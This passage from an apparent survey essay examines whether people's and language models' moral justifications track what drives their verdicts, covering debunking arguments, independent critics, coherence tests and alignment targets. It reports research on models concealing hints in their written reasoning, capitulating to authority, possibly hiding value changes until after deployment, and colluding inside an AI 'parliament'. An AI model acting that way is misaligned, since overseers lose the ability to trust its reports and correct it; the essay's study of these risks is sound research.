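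They also argue that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, while the human majority often produced only outward agreement. In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from what people privately wrote, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group that heard the AI's reasons. But the figure was 0.8 per cent for the AI that gave no reasons, which the researchers think had little influence. People may have had no motive to pretend to agree with a machine.

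Interviews suggest that participants took the AI's reasons in different ways. One said that the fundamental moral principles were built into the AI and considered it more knowledgeable about morality than themselves. Another had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that all the people involved had been in the same position. The first participant seems to have deferred to the AI as an authority, and the second to have considered its argument. The experiment can't show which reaction was more common, because the AI gave no group plainly bad reasons.

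Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Debaters learn to argue for whichever side they are given, so outdoing them is a sign of skill at persuasion, which a system could also use to defend a bad conclusion. If a developer has an AI system explain its moral verdicts and counts people's agreement as confirmation that the verdicts are right, she may mostly be measuring how persuasive the system is.

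### Separating good arguments from persuasive ones

Paxton's team compared two arguments, but two arguments differ in more than quality. One may be longer, more vivid or more familiar. Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the argument the same and changing the case.

Participants would judge the doctor who considers lying about a scan. In one version, the hospital will later send the patient her results. In the other, nobody else will see the scan before she dies of something unrelated. Half the readers of each version would also read an argument that the lie is wrong because the patient will find out and stop trusting her doctors, and the other half would read no argument. The argument would have the same wording, length and tone in both versions, but it applies only to the first.

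Suppose the argument raises the average rating of wrongness by F points when it fits the case and by M points when it doesn't. The average of F and M measures how persuasive the argument is, while F − M measures how much its relevance matters to people. On a scale from 0 to 100, F might be 12 and M 10 for people without training, while F might be 6 and M 1 for philosophers. The argument would then move untrained people by 11 points on average and philosophers by only 3.5, but its relevance would make a difference of 2 points for untrained people and 5 for philosophers. The philosophers would be better at responding to the reason, but a researcher who recorded only how far people moved would conclude that they were less responsive.

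The researchers could also tell some participants that the argument came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. If the AI label raised F and M by the same amount, people would be deferring to the AI regardless of the argument's content. The researchers should also ask all participants whether they believe the lie could stay hidden, since Royzman's students doubted the story they read. Someone who thinks the patient might find out has a good reason to be moved by the argument in both versions.

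This design tests only whether people notice that an argument is relevant, and a relevant argument can still be weak. People disagree about whether sparing a patient months of dread could justify a breach of trust, so researchers can't label one side's argument as the good one. They could instead ask people who condemn the lie to rank several arguments for it by how hard they are to answer, then test whether the higher-ranked arguments shift other people's verdicts more. These judges would have no motive to overrate the arguments, although they might underrate the ones that worry them most.

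## Whether a justification given afterwards can still be good evidence

Mathematical proofs are a counterexample to premise 4 of the challenge, which is that reasons people produce after reaching a verdict are poor evidence. Suppose a mathematician adds up the first few odd numbers, sees that 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3², and guesses that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². She feels sure of this long before she has a proof. Then she notices that the difference between n² and (n + 1)² is 2n + 1, which is exactly the next odd number, so if the pattern holds for one n, it also holds for the next. The proof played no part in her guess, and she was looking only for arguments that supported it, but the proof still shows that she was right.

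How someone came to a belief is therefore a separate question from what supports it. Guy Kahane gives another example in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). Some people have speculated that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Kahane replies that even if they did, anyone who wants to reject those views has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave. Treating the cause as a refutation would be an example of the genetic fallacy.

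A sceptic can accept both examples and still distrust Daniel's reason for condemning the doctor's lie. Anyone who knows some algebra can check the proof, and if the guess had been false, no valid proof would have existed. Moral justifications are easier to produce. In the Swedish park experiment, many people argued fluently for the opposite of the answer they had ticked a few minutes earlier.

The sceptic is right about that, but people can check some parts of a moral justification. Daniel says the patient will find out. A developer can ask the hospital whether it sends patients their results, and ask Daniel whether he would allow the lie if it didn't. Nobody can look up whether the breach of trust matters more than the months of dread the lie would spare the patient. The best available check on that may be somebody else's judgment.

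### What a critic adds

An imperfect check can still be very useful, but hearing a fluent justification may provide almost no evidence that a verdict is well supported. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 1,000 verdicts and expects 600 of them to be well supported, meaning that the reasons that really apply favour them. Her confidence in any one verdict is then 60 per cent. People can produce a fluent justification for 570 of the well-supported verdicts (95 per cent) and 360 of the others (90 per cent). When she hears a fluent justification, her confidence should therefore rise only to 570 out of 930, or about 61 per cent, as we would expect from premise 4.

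She now gives the justifications to an independent critic, who accepts 80 per cent of those for well-supported verdicts and 30 per cent of the others. The critic therefore accepts 456 justifications for well-supported verdicts and 108 for the others, so her confidence in a verdict should be about 81 per cent if the critic accepts its justification and about 31 per cent if the critic rejects it. The justifications are the same as before, and people still thought of them after reaching their verdicts, so the gain comes entirely from the critic's ability to tell good justifications from bad ones.

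But the critic has to make different mistakes from the speaker. Suppose half of the unsupported verdicts come from a prejudice that the speaker and the critic share, and the critic accepts 80 per cent of the justifications for those verdicts.

| Critic | Accepts if the verdict is well supported | Accepts if it isn't | Confidence after acceptance | Confidence after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
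| Independent | 80% | 30% | 81% | 31% |
| Shares the prejudice behind half of the unsupported verdicts | 80% | 55% | 70% | 41% |
| Shares the prejudice behind all of them | 80% | 80% | 61% | 61% |

In the last row, the critic's agreement provides no evidence, and a developer who thought the critic was independent would be 81 per cent confident rather than the correct 61 per cent. More critics with the same prejudice wouldn't help. A hostile critic who rejects everything wouldn't help either, because her rejections don't depend on whether the verdict is well supported.

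Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes a man, Alex, who tries to check a faculty by using it. A colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home he sees three geese in a field. He reasons that if he were hallucinating, he would only be imagining the geese, but he is actually seeing them, so he can't be hallucinating. Koon thinks this reasoning fails because when we have evidence against a way of forming beliefs, we must set its results aside while we decide whether to trust it.

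Daniel would break this rule if he answered doubts about his intuition by consulting it again. A developer can break it less obviously, for instance by having philosophers review each other's verdicts after all reading the cases in the same order.

### What it takes to debunk a verdict

A sceptic could also attack the verdict itself with a debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab is native to Australia), but you are no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true.

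Evolutionary debunking arguments combine a causal premise, that natural selection shaped some or all of our values, with an epistemic premise, that natural selection doesn't track moral truth. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay, 2023) illustrates both with the belief that caring for one's young is good. Animals that hold this belief leave more healthy offspring, and would do so whether or not it was true. If both premises hold, the conclusion is that our values are unjustified, which is weaker than saying they are false.

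A debunker gets much less than this from findings about post-hoc reasoning. If Haidt is right about Daniel, we know that the thought of a hospital letter didn't produce his verdict, but we don't know what did. A debunker has to identify the source of the verdict and then show that that source doesn't track the truth.

In the illustrative figures, hearing Daniel's reason raises the developer's confidence in the verdict from 60 to 61 per cent. If she then learns that he invented the reason afterwards, her confidence should fall no lower than 60 per cent. It should fall further only if she learns something bad about where the verdict came from. Suppose she finds out that it came from a prejudice and her confidence drops to 30 per cent. If Daniel's justification then survives the independent critic, her confidence should rise to about 55 per cent.

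Nearly every belief has some causes that don't depend on whether it is true, so a debunker must also show that such a cause kept anything more sensitive to the truth from guiding the belief. In an example McKay borrows from Kahane, someone believes he is sitting at a red table partly because the lights are on, and they would be on whatever colour the table was. His belief is still justified, because his eyes respond to the colour.

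### Whether these arguments prove too much

Local debunking arguments target particular values. Dale and Saad mention attempts to debunk egoism, retribution and the preference for our own species, as well as Greene's argument against deontological intuitions. A developer who takes a local argument seriously can look for critics whose judgment doesn't depend on the suspect values.

Global arguments, such as those of Joyce and Sharon Street, target all moral beliefs. If they succeed, no critic is independent, and everybody belongs in the last row of the table.

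The philosopher William FitzPatrick resists global arguments by pointing to the reasons people give. If someone asks why the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong, we answer that it is cruel and unjust and deprives them of basic human goods. FitzPatrick thinks we believe it is wrong because we have grasped these reasons. Haidt would say this assumes what is in dispute, though FitzPatrick could reply that reasons we grasp later can still support the belief.

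McKay raises a different objection, which applies even to that reply. To reflect on whether an act is wrong, people already need some sense of what makes acts wrong, and evolution has shaped that sense too. Similarly, a scientist who gets inaccurate data from incompetent assistants can't make the data accurate by thinking hard about them. McKay doubts that culture can supply a better starting point, because moral ideas spread when they win adherents or help a group grow, and false ideas can do both.

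One worry is that this kind of argument would undermine far more than morality. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them, for instance. Koon answers that debunkers don't have to demand such proof. They need only the weaker principle that we should give up beliefs when the independent evidence, on balance, suggests that their source is unreliable. We have no such evidence against vision, since seeing accurately helped our ancestors find food and avoid predators. But the moral sense, on Koon's account, evolved mainly to help small groups cooperate, and things that evolve or are designed for one function are usually bad at most others.

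Katia Vavova objects that we can't tell whether we are likely to be wrong about morality without assuming something about what morality is like. Koon replies with a story in which a physicist tells Pete that a clicking black box detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. When Pete later learns that the box is a defective metronome, he should stop trusting its clicks, even though he still has no idea what such a field would be.

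It is a good reply to Vavova, but it leaves the comparison with mathematics unsettled. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) argues that a purely causal explanation of competent mathematical beliefs would be incomplete because it would leave out people's grasp of the mathematics. If there are moral truths and people sometimes recognize them, a purely causal explanation of moral beliefs would be incomplete in the same way. A debunker will say that this assumption needs defending. Koon also admits that the rule about setting suspect results aside is the least secure part of the argument, and some philosophers reject it.

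Koon, Joyce and Street direct their arguments at moral realism, the view that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Koon hopes readers will give up realism and keep their moral beliefs. These arguments may therefore be less of a threat to a developer who, like Lazar, doesn't assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers. Dale and Saad warn that they still pose some threat. Suppose moral facts are whatever people would settle on after fully informed reflection, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If people would drop that belief on learning how it evolved, the way it evolved is evidence against it.

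### Four kinds of alignment target

Dale and Saad wrote their paper to work out what debunking arguments mean for AI alignment. Saad's list of his publications, *Research by Theme*, still gives it as a 2024 working paper, and it doesn't seem to have any published replies. They don't claim that any debunking argument succeeds, but even an unsound one could mislead an engineer who is deciding which values to give a system, or persuade the system itself.

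They distinguish four kinds of target. A *psychological* target is what humans prefer, or would prefer with full information. A *procedural* target is whatever a procedure such as a referendum selects. A *direct normative* target states the values in moral terms, for instance "benefit all sentient beings". An *indirect normative* target picks out the values without listing them, for instance "whatever the true moral theory endorses". Lazar's aim of responding appropriately to the reasons that apply seems closest to an indirect normative target. A developer who learns those reasons from annotators' comments adds a psychological element.

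Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments bear on all four alignment targets. One of their examples is François Jaquet's argument that people value their own species above others because of tribal tendencies, and that this origin undermines the belief that their species matters more. If the target is human preferences, people who hear the argument may change theirs. They may also already prefer that AI systems follow the best evidence or defer to experts who accept the argument.

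If the target is a procedure, the argument could change how people vote, or make it seem wrong to let a majority decide that animals don't count. Other debunking arguments could discredit some people's preferences as inputs, or the beliefs about fairness that led us to choose the procedure. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a related objection, that aligning AI with principles from a fair process would require developers to define a fair process.

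A direct normative target such as "benefit humans" would look too narrow if Jaquet is right. "Whatever the true moral theory endorses" doesn't mention species, so his argument doesn't affect it. But somebody had to judge that the true moral theory was the right target, rather than, say, the values of a virtuous person, and a global debunking argument would apply to that judgment too.

This shows that a developer can't avoid debunking arguments by choosing a different kind of target, but not that the arguments would change much. Dale and Saad consider global debunking arguments the least plausible, because rejecting an argument can be more reasonable than giving up a large part of what we believe. How vulnerable preferences are to these arguments also depends on what people want, and many people may not want an AI system to revise their values because of an evolutionary theory.

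### A system that changes its mind

Even if developers give a system the right values, it could abandon them after reading a debunking argument. Dale and Saad doubt that anyone could prevent this by hiding the arguments, because the premises are scattered across huge datasets and a capable system could find them online. Hiding the arguments might even backfire, because a system that noticed the gap could infer that they were good enough to be worth suppressing.

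If a system first met debunking arguments after its release, its values could shift when nobody was testing for it. Training it on these arguments beforehand also has risks. A system that learned to accept all of them would soon stop being aligned. One that learned to accept Jaquet's argument might also reject other attachments with tribal roots, such as special concern for friends and family. A system trained this way might hide a change in its values until after deployment, or look for arguments for values that are easier to satisfy. It could also apply the same reasoning to its own training, since its values came from people with evolved biases.

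One proposal for supervising difficult reasoning is to split it into steps and have copies of an AI system work on each. Dale and Saad think this might work for a mathematical proof of 10,000 lines. AI systems could probably also check whether a debunking argument is logically valid. The harder questions of what evolution selected for and when a belief's origin undermines it are too entangled with each other and with the rest of philosophy to divide up cleanly. So the sceptic's contrast between proofs and moral justifications is also a problem for automated checking.

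Dale and Saad conclude that a system should err on the side of changing its values too little. They reason that responding wrongly to debunking arguments could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. People should also be able to correct the system's mistakes later.

### A parliament of AI systems

Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems that think differently from one another. They want it to be able to respond to debunking arguments, err towards caution, let overseers correct it, and not cost so much that developers choose something less safe. Developers would give the parliament power, but it could act only if most or all of its members agreed. A bad argument that convinced one member would probably fail to convince another, so the parliament would do nothing. If doing nothing turned out to be a mistake, overseers could update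 the members.

Dale and Saad sketch a test in which developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The developers show the models fabricated evidence that evolution led people to believe premature death is bad, for reasons unconnected to any moral fact. The models then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The group passes the test if at least one model votes against the killing. Dale and Saad don't report running the test, and they leave the question of how well the approach works largely to experiments.

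The proposal depends on the members making different mistakes, just as the developer's check depended on an independent critic. If each member falls for a bad argument 20 per cent of the time, all three will fall for it less than 1 per cent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 per cent of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Three copies of one model share the same training text, so asking them to play different characters may not make them very independent. Dale and Saad also suggest using different architectures and training data, which seems more promising.

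Requiring agreement also blocks good changes. If each of the three members independently accepts a sound correction 70 per cent of the time, all three will accept it only 34 per cent of the time. Dale and Saad accept this where delay does little harm, but acknowledge that the approach is poorly suited to combat and motorway driving. They also consider letting the members debate before they vote. Debate might make the decisions easier for overseers to understand, but the members could fall into groupthink or collude.

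Members that disagreed about moral theory could still share a prejudice if they had all learned from the same annotators. Suppose the annotators thought it harmless to lie to elderly patients and had a fluent justification. The utilitarian might approve because the lie spares distress, and the deontologist because the patient has supposedly agreed to leave such decisions to her doctor. The vote would be unanimous, but the developer would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the annotators.

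## What language models do with human moral justifications

Annotators can pass on their way of justifying verdicts to a language model, as well as their prejudices. The model first learns to predict text that people wrote, including many moral arguments, and developers then train it to give answers that people approve of. Neither step checks whether the reasons in an answer influenced its verdict. A model could therefore learn which verdicts people give and which reasons they accept without learning to judge by those reasons. If people mostly find their reasons after reaching a verdict, then most of the reasons in the text it learned from didn't produce the verdicts they support.

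### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge the same 500 short moral cases. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case, as did seven models, including three the researchers class as frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2). In 300 of the cases, people and models also picked their reasons from a list. Someone who judged an everyday act wrong, for example, could select any of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect.

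The frontier models matched the annotators' majority verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases, and pairs of annotators agreed in 88 per cent. This comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are, because two annotators can outvote a third's mistake, so the majority is easier to match than an individual. A fourth annotator like the first three would have matched their majority in 88 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on how much the disagreements clustered in a few hard cases. So the models did about as well as a typical annotator, or a little worse.

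People and models agreed less about reasons.

| | Annotators with each other | Models with annotators | Frontier models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, all cases | 88% | 88–89% (frontier models with the majority) | 91% |
| Reason chosen in justice cases | 73% | 65% | 76% |
| Reason chosen for accepting or rejecting an excuse | 63% | 54% | 77% |
| Principles chosen in everyday cases (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
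| Principles chosen in cases about excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Each overlap score is the number of principles that both people chose, divided by the number that either chose. Suppose Ruth condemns a lie as untruthful and disrespectful, and Daniel condemns it as untruthful and harmful. They agree on the verdict but share only one principle out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. An overlap of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean that people agreed about reasons 42 per cent of the time, and the scores can't be compared directly with the percentages.

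The rows where everyone chose a single reason are easier to compare with the verdicts, but people who guess will agree more often with two options than with four or five. Corrected for chance, agreement on verdicts was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. The shares that Machidon and colleagues report imply roughly 0.53 for reasons in justice cases. People's reasons seem to vary considerably more than their verdicts.

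So people have no single set of reasons for a model to match. A model that copied one annotator perfectly would overlap with the others by only about 0.42 in everyday cases, and the models' 0.35 isn't far below that. The frontier models overlapped much more with each other. They seem to have learned a narrower range of justifications than people use, so models from different companies may be less independent as critics than developers hope.

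People and models differed most clearly on excuses. In one case, a driver says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators labelled it irrelevant, while every model labelled it morally wrong. Across all the excuse cases, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38 per cent) and frontier models chose "morally wrong" most often (57 per cent). Machidon and colleagues conclude that models respond to whatever is morally striking in a situation rather than to whether the excuse bears on the duty.

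But the models may use the label loosely. In another case, someone says he doesn't have to walk the dog soon because he walked it yesterday. Several models called this excuse morally wrong too, although there is nothing wrong with having walked a dog. A developer could test how a model judged the driver's excuse by changing it to "I borrowed this car." A model that rejected the original excuse only because of the theft might accept this one, while a model that understood that the toll doesn't depend on how he got the car should reject both.

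The study also covers only the reasons annotators stated, which might not be what led to their judgments. The five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so a wider group might have varied even more.

### The vocabulary of principle

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the bolder suggestion that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without making them reason maturely. They call this "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's and one about whether a doctor should tell the truth, and used other language models to sort more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. Eighty-six per cent of the answers fell into the two highest stages, in which people appeal to abstract principles. The researchers estimate that only about 20 per cent of people reason at those stages.

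The uniform scores are weak evidence that models ignore the details of each dilemma. Kasat and colleagues interpret them that way because the average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas. But nearly every answer fell into the top two of six categories, so the scale can't register much difference between them. A model could defend stealing the drug by appealing to a right to life, condemn the doctor's lie by appealing to the patient's autonomy, and score 5 both times. The models' choices did depend on the dilemma, since nearly all of them broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise cases, and nearly all followed it in the doctor's case.

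Models could also have learned this vocabulary and come to judge by it, as a law student who picks up the language of rights may start to judge by rights. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the answers developers train models to give, which could make their argument circular. The scoring models had similar training and may have given that style higher scores. Haidt had a similar doubt about people's answers to Kohlberg.

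A mismatch between a model's choices and its reasons would be better evidence of ventriloquism. Kasat and colleagues find that choices and reasons were broadly aligned in most models. But some, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associate with lower stages. Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons, so this finding depends on how the researchers assign them to choices. They seem to treat breaking the rule as the principled option. If so, a model that tells the doctor not to lie because he should respect his patient could wrongly count as inconsistent.

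Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Kasat and colleagues measure how far each model's distribution of stages diverges from the human one, where 0 means identical. They give a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 in one place but say elsewhere that every model exceeds 0.60. They also report that 14 per cent of all answers fell below Stage 5. But their breakdown by model shows such answers from only two models, at about 11 per cent of each model's answers, which would be less than 2 per cent of the total. Models probably do favour the language of principle more than people do, but the reported size of the difference is unreliable.

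### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but something else may already have determined the conclusion, which would make the reasoning post-hoc.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' written reasoning can misrepresent what caused their answers. When the correct answer to every worked example in a prompt was (A), models tended to choose (A) for a new question too, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Chen and colleagues found similar omissions in 2025 in models trained specifically to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which often used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. The shoppers who chose the right-most stockings likewise explained their choice by talking about quality.

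The 2026 evidence on moral questions is less direct, because it shows what changes a model's verdict but not whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) describes how models respond when a prompt invokes a moral authority on the other side. By the paper's measure of harmful capitulation, GPT-4o, an older model, gave in about 10 per cent of the time at baseline, 32 per cent when it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, and 56 per cent when it could reason at length. Asking for more reasoning therefore changed the verdicts, but the reasoning seems to have helped the model reach the authority's answer, much as people expecting a conversation shift their opinions towards the other person's.

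*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered moral cases and counted how often four reasoning models changed their verdicts. The rates ranged from 17 per cent for o3-mini to 23 per cent for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B often checked its reasoning with phrases like "but wait", yet it was the least stable of the four, especially when only surface features of the case had changed. This doesn't show that checking caused the instability, since ambiguous cases prompted more checking and are also the cases where any judge is most likely to waver. Still, a developer shouldn't treat visible deliberation as a sign that a verdict is stable, just as she shouldn't rely on a philosopher's confidence that the order of cases didn't affect his judgment.

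In principle, researchers can look inside a model to see what produced its verdict. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which of a small model's artificial neurons were most active on 54 moral prompts. Another AI system had written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and about 5 per cent of the neurons listed had descriptions related to ethics. These neurons were roughly four times as common among the ten most active as in the full list.

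Dasdan and colleagues do not conclude that these neurons drove the verdicts. A mention of death in the prompt can activate a neuron that doesn't influence the answer, and the model might represent a moral consideration in neurons whose descriptions never mention ethics. To test whether the neurons influence the verdict, researchers would have to suppress or strengthen their activity and see whether the verdict changes. This would be a cleaner test than using foul smells, as the disgust experiments did, because researchers can change the activity directly and repeat the identical prompt. Dasdan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such changes altered models' moral outputs, but nobody has yet used the method to check models' stated reasons on a large scale.

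### Models as a source of considerations

The evidence is more favourable on whether models can identify the considerations relevant to a case, but few researchers have tested this. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' moral competence and found that all but one tested verdicts, while only 33 required justifications.

*MoReBench*, in which philosophers wrote criteria for analysing moral cases, is among the most thorough tests of reasoning. Chiu and colleagues had two experts independently check whether models' answers met the criteria, and the experts agreed well (0.75 after correcting for chance). This shows that people can agree on whether an answer mentions a consideration, but not that another philosopher would have listed the same considerations. The annotators' varied choices of principle suggest that another philosopher's list might have been different.

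Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the original scores understated models' moral knowledge, because models don't fully use it when they analyse a case. When models wrote the criteria themselves, even very small ones did well. The criteria from Llama 3.2 3B covered 81 per cent of what the philosophers had listed, although its ordinary analyses of the same cases scored only 54 per cent. A developer who reads a model's good list of considerations should therefore not assume that the model will weigh all of them when it reaches a verdict.

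GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also revised the philosophers' criteria. *MoReBench* requires each criterion to be general enough that most good answers would meet it. The two models flagged 44 per cent of the criteria as too specific and rewrote them, which raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. Some rise was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. The score of the small model Gemma 3 4B rose from 69.7 to 89.0, almost level with models many times its size. Perhaps basic moral analysis of a written case is easy for all of them, or perhaps the revised criteria are too loose to separate a good analysis from a mediocre one.

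Across 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's criteria and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. Many of the models' extra points are advice about writing a good analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The models and the philosophers had about the same number of extra points on consequences, but the models had 185 on deception or manipulation, compared with the philosophers' 23.

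Such lists are useful to a developer who wants to know which considerations count, even if they reveal nothing about what causes the models' verdicts. If a list includes the point that the doctor's lie would stop the patient from planning her last months, people can judge whether this matters without asking where the idea came from. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

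### Why a reason should hold across cases

Lazar points out that current models can easily justify either side of a single problem. He thinks we can be more confident that a model's justifications reflect what drives its judgments if those judgments are coherent across many cases. A stated reason has implications for other cases, so a developer can check whether the model's verdicts in those cases are consistent with it.

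In an example with invented figures, a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the reason a model gives guides its verdicts. If it does, she can use it to correctly predict the model's verdict on a new version of the case 90 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, she will still be right 60 per cent of the time, because many different reasons support the same verdicts. Four correct predictions in a row should raise her confidence from 50 to about 84 per cent, and eight should raise it to about 96 per cent, while a fluent explanation of one verdict would hardly change it.

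In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) developed a test of coherence, though it covers preferences between outcomes, not stated moral reasons. They took statements describing outcomes and made seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. In an invented example, the versions might range from a village getting a clinic that opens one morning a month to it getting one with a doctor always on duty. The model then chose 20 times between each version and an unrelated outcome, such as a new museum wing.

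As the clinic improves, the model should never become less likely to choose it. A model that chose the seven versions 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent of the time would pass. If it chose the fifth version 48 per cent of the time instead of 65, it would fail, because it would choose a better clinic less often than a worse one. Ajayi and colleagues repeated the test with 100 sets of statements and 30 comparison outcomes for each, so every model took 3,000 tests.

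Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on had the best result, 80 per cent, and the average across 16 model configurations was 60 per cent. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text, passed 10 per cent. Models ranked the versions correctly 97 per cent of the time when they compared them directly, so the failures weren't due to confusion about which version was better. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, in one case from 25 to 58 per cent, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 80 to 71.

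Models were much less coherent about religion and personal freedom than about the protection of life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. This would fit the finding that people share verdicts more than reasons. Ruth and Daniel may each be coherent, but a model that learned from both could follow Ruth's reason in one case and Daniel's in the next. Lazar hypothesizes instead that training gives a model stable values only on topics close to those it covered, but he hasn't yet tested this.

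*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) comes closer to testing moral reasons because it checks whether models apply a single moral framework coherently to closely related cases. In the worst conditions, their answers were inconsistent 78 per cent of the time. The study used few scenarios and put each question in a separate prompt, so models could not detect and correct conflicts between their answers. Lazar thinks part of coherence is resolving such conflicts when they appear.

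A model can also score well by ignoring what the test varies. In the clinic test, a model passes if it never chooses the clinic less often as the clinic gets better, so one that chose it 100 per cent of the time in all seven versions would get full marks. That may be reasonable if even the worst clinic is better than a museum wing, but a model that ignored the clinic's quality could produce the same result. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58 per cent of the tests with reasoning on, the lowest share of any configuration. The untrained GLM model showed one in 87 per cent. *JevBench* (2026), which tests whether models' probability judgments fit together, reports a more extreme case, in which a reference that ignored the question beat all 21 models on coherence even though its accuracy was no better than chance.

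A developer should therefore choose cases where the verdict should change if it depends on the stated reason. Suppose a model gives Daniel's reason, that the patient will find out, but condemns the doctor's lie even when nobody could discover it. Its verdicts are consistent, but they can't all depend on that reason. The model may have a second reason, so the developer should ask for all its reasons before she shows it the other versions. If she asks afterwards, the model can supply a new reason for each verdict.

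## Whether AI should match human reasoning, idealize it or be justifiable to people

A developer who can show that a model's verdicts follow from the reasons it gives still has to decide which reasons it should respond to. The model could match human reasoning, faults included, or follow the reasoning people would do under better conditions. It could also reason in its own way, provided that it acts on grounds the people affected could accept.

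These aims can lead to different decisions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that manages a project for David. If next week's launch succeeds, his team will share a $1.2 million bonus pool and everyone on it, including Chloe, will have secure work for two years. The assistant urgently needs an old email thread that software has moved to Chloe's personal archive, but Chloe is away on an urgent family trip and nobody can reach her. The assistant has a general rule against searching colleagues' archives because they are private, but this thread is about work and contains nothing sensitive. The assistant must decide whether to open it.

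### Doing what a colleague would do

A developer who chooses matching can measure her progress by comparing the system's judgments with people's. Users can also predict the system's behaviour without studying how it works. Chloe has dealt with colleagues for years and knows roughly what a decent one would do about her archive, so she knows roughly what to expect from an assistant that does the same.

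Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, tried this on a large scale by training a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgments that crowd workers had made about everyday situations. On situations it hadn't seen before, Delphi matched the crowd workers' judgments 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time. Delphi's judgments also changed with the details of a situation. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It classed mowing the lawn late at night as rude, unless you lived in the middle of nowhere.

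Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi had pervasive biases and inconsistencies. Some of the bias may come from the people whose judgments it learned. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that 82 per cent of the annotators for one of Delphi's five datasets identified as white. A more varied group would help, but people from very different backgrounds can still share a prejudice, and a system that matches their judgments will reproduce it.

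*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a more basic objection. Jiang's team called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning it captures what people think is right. The critics reply that a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that makes such judgments does more than describe opinion. Their objection would be weaker against a system that reported only that most annotators had called something rude. But David's assistant has to do something about the archive, and a developer who lets it act on predicted opinion is treating opinion as the right standard.

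It is also unclear what matching human reasoning means, because people's verdicts, the principles behind those verdicts and the reasons people state can differ. In a hypothetical survey, most people say the assistant should leave the archive alone and give its privacy as the reason. But when researchers vary the case, people object if Chloe could discover the access in a log and rarely object if she couldn't. An assistant that matched the stated reason would stay out of the archive in both versions, while one that matched the principle behind the verdicts would stay out only when there was a log. Few of us would want an assistant whose respect for privacy depended on whether it could be caught.

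The developer could have the assistant match people only where their verdicts, operative principles and stated reasons agree, and refer the other cases back to them. That would keep most of the predictability, since the three probably agree about most everyday conduct. But it would give the assistant little guidance in situations unlike those it trained on, the situations that worry Lazar most.

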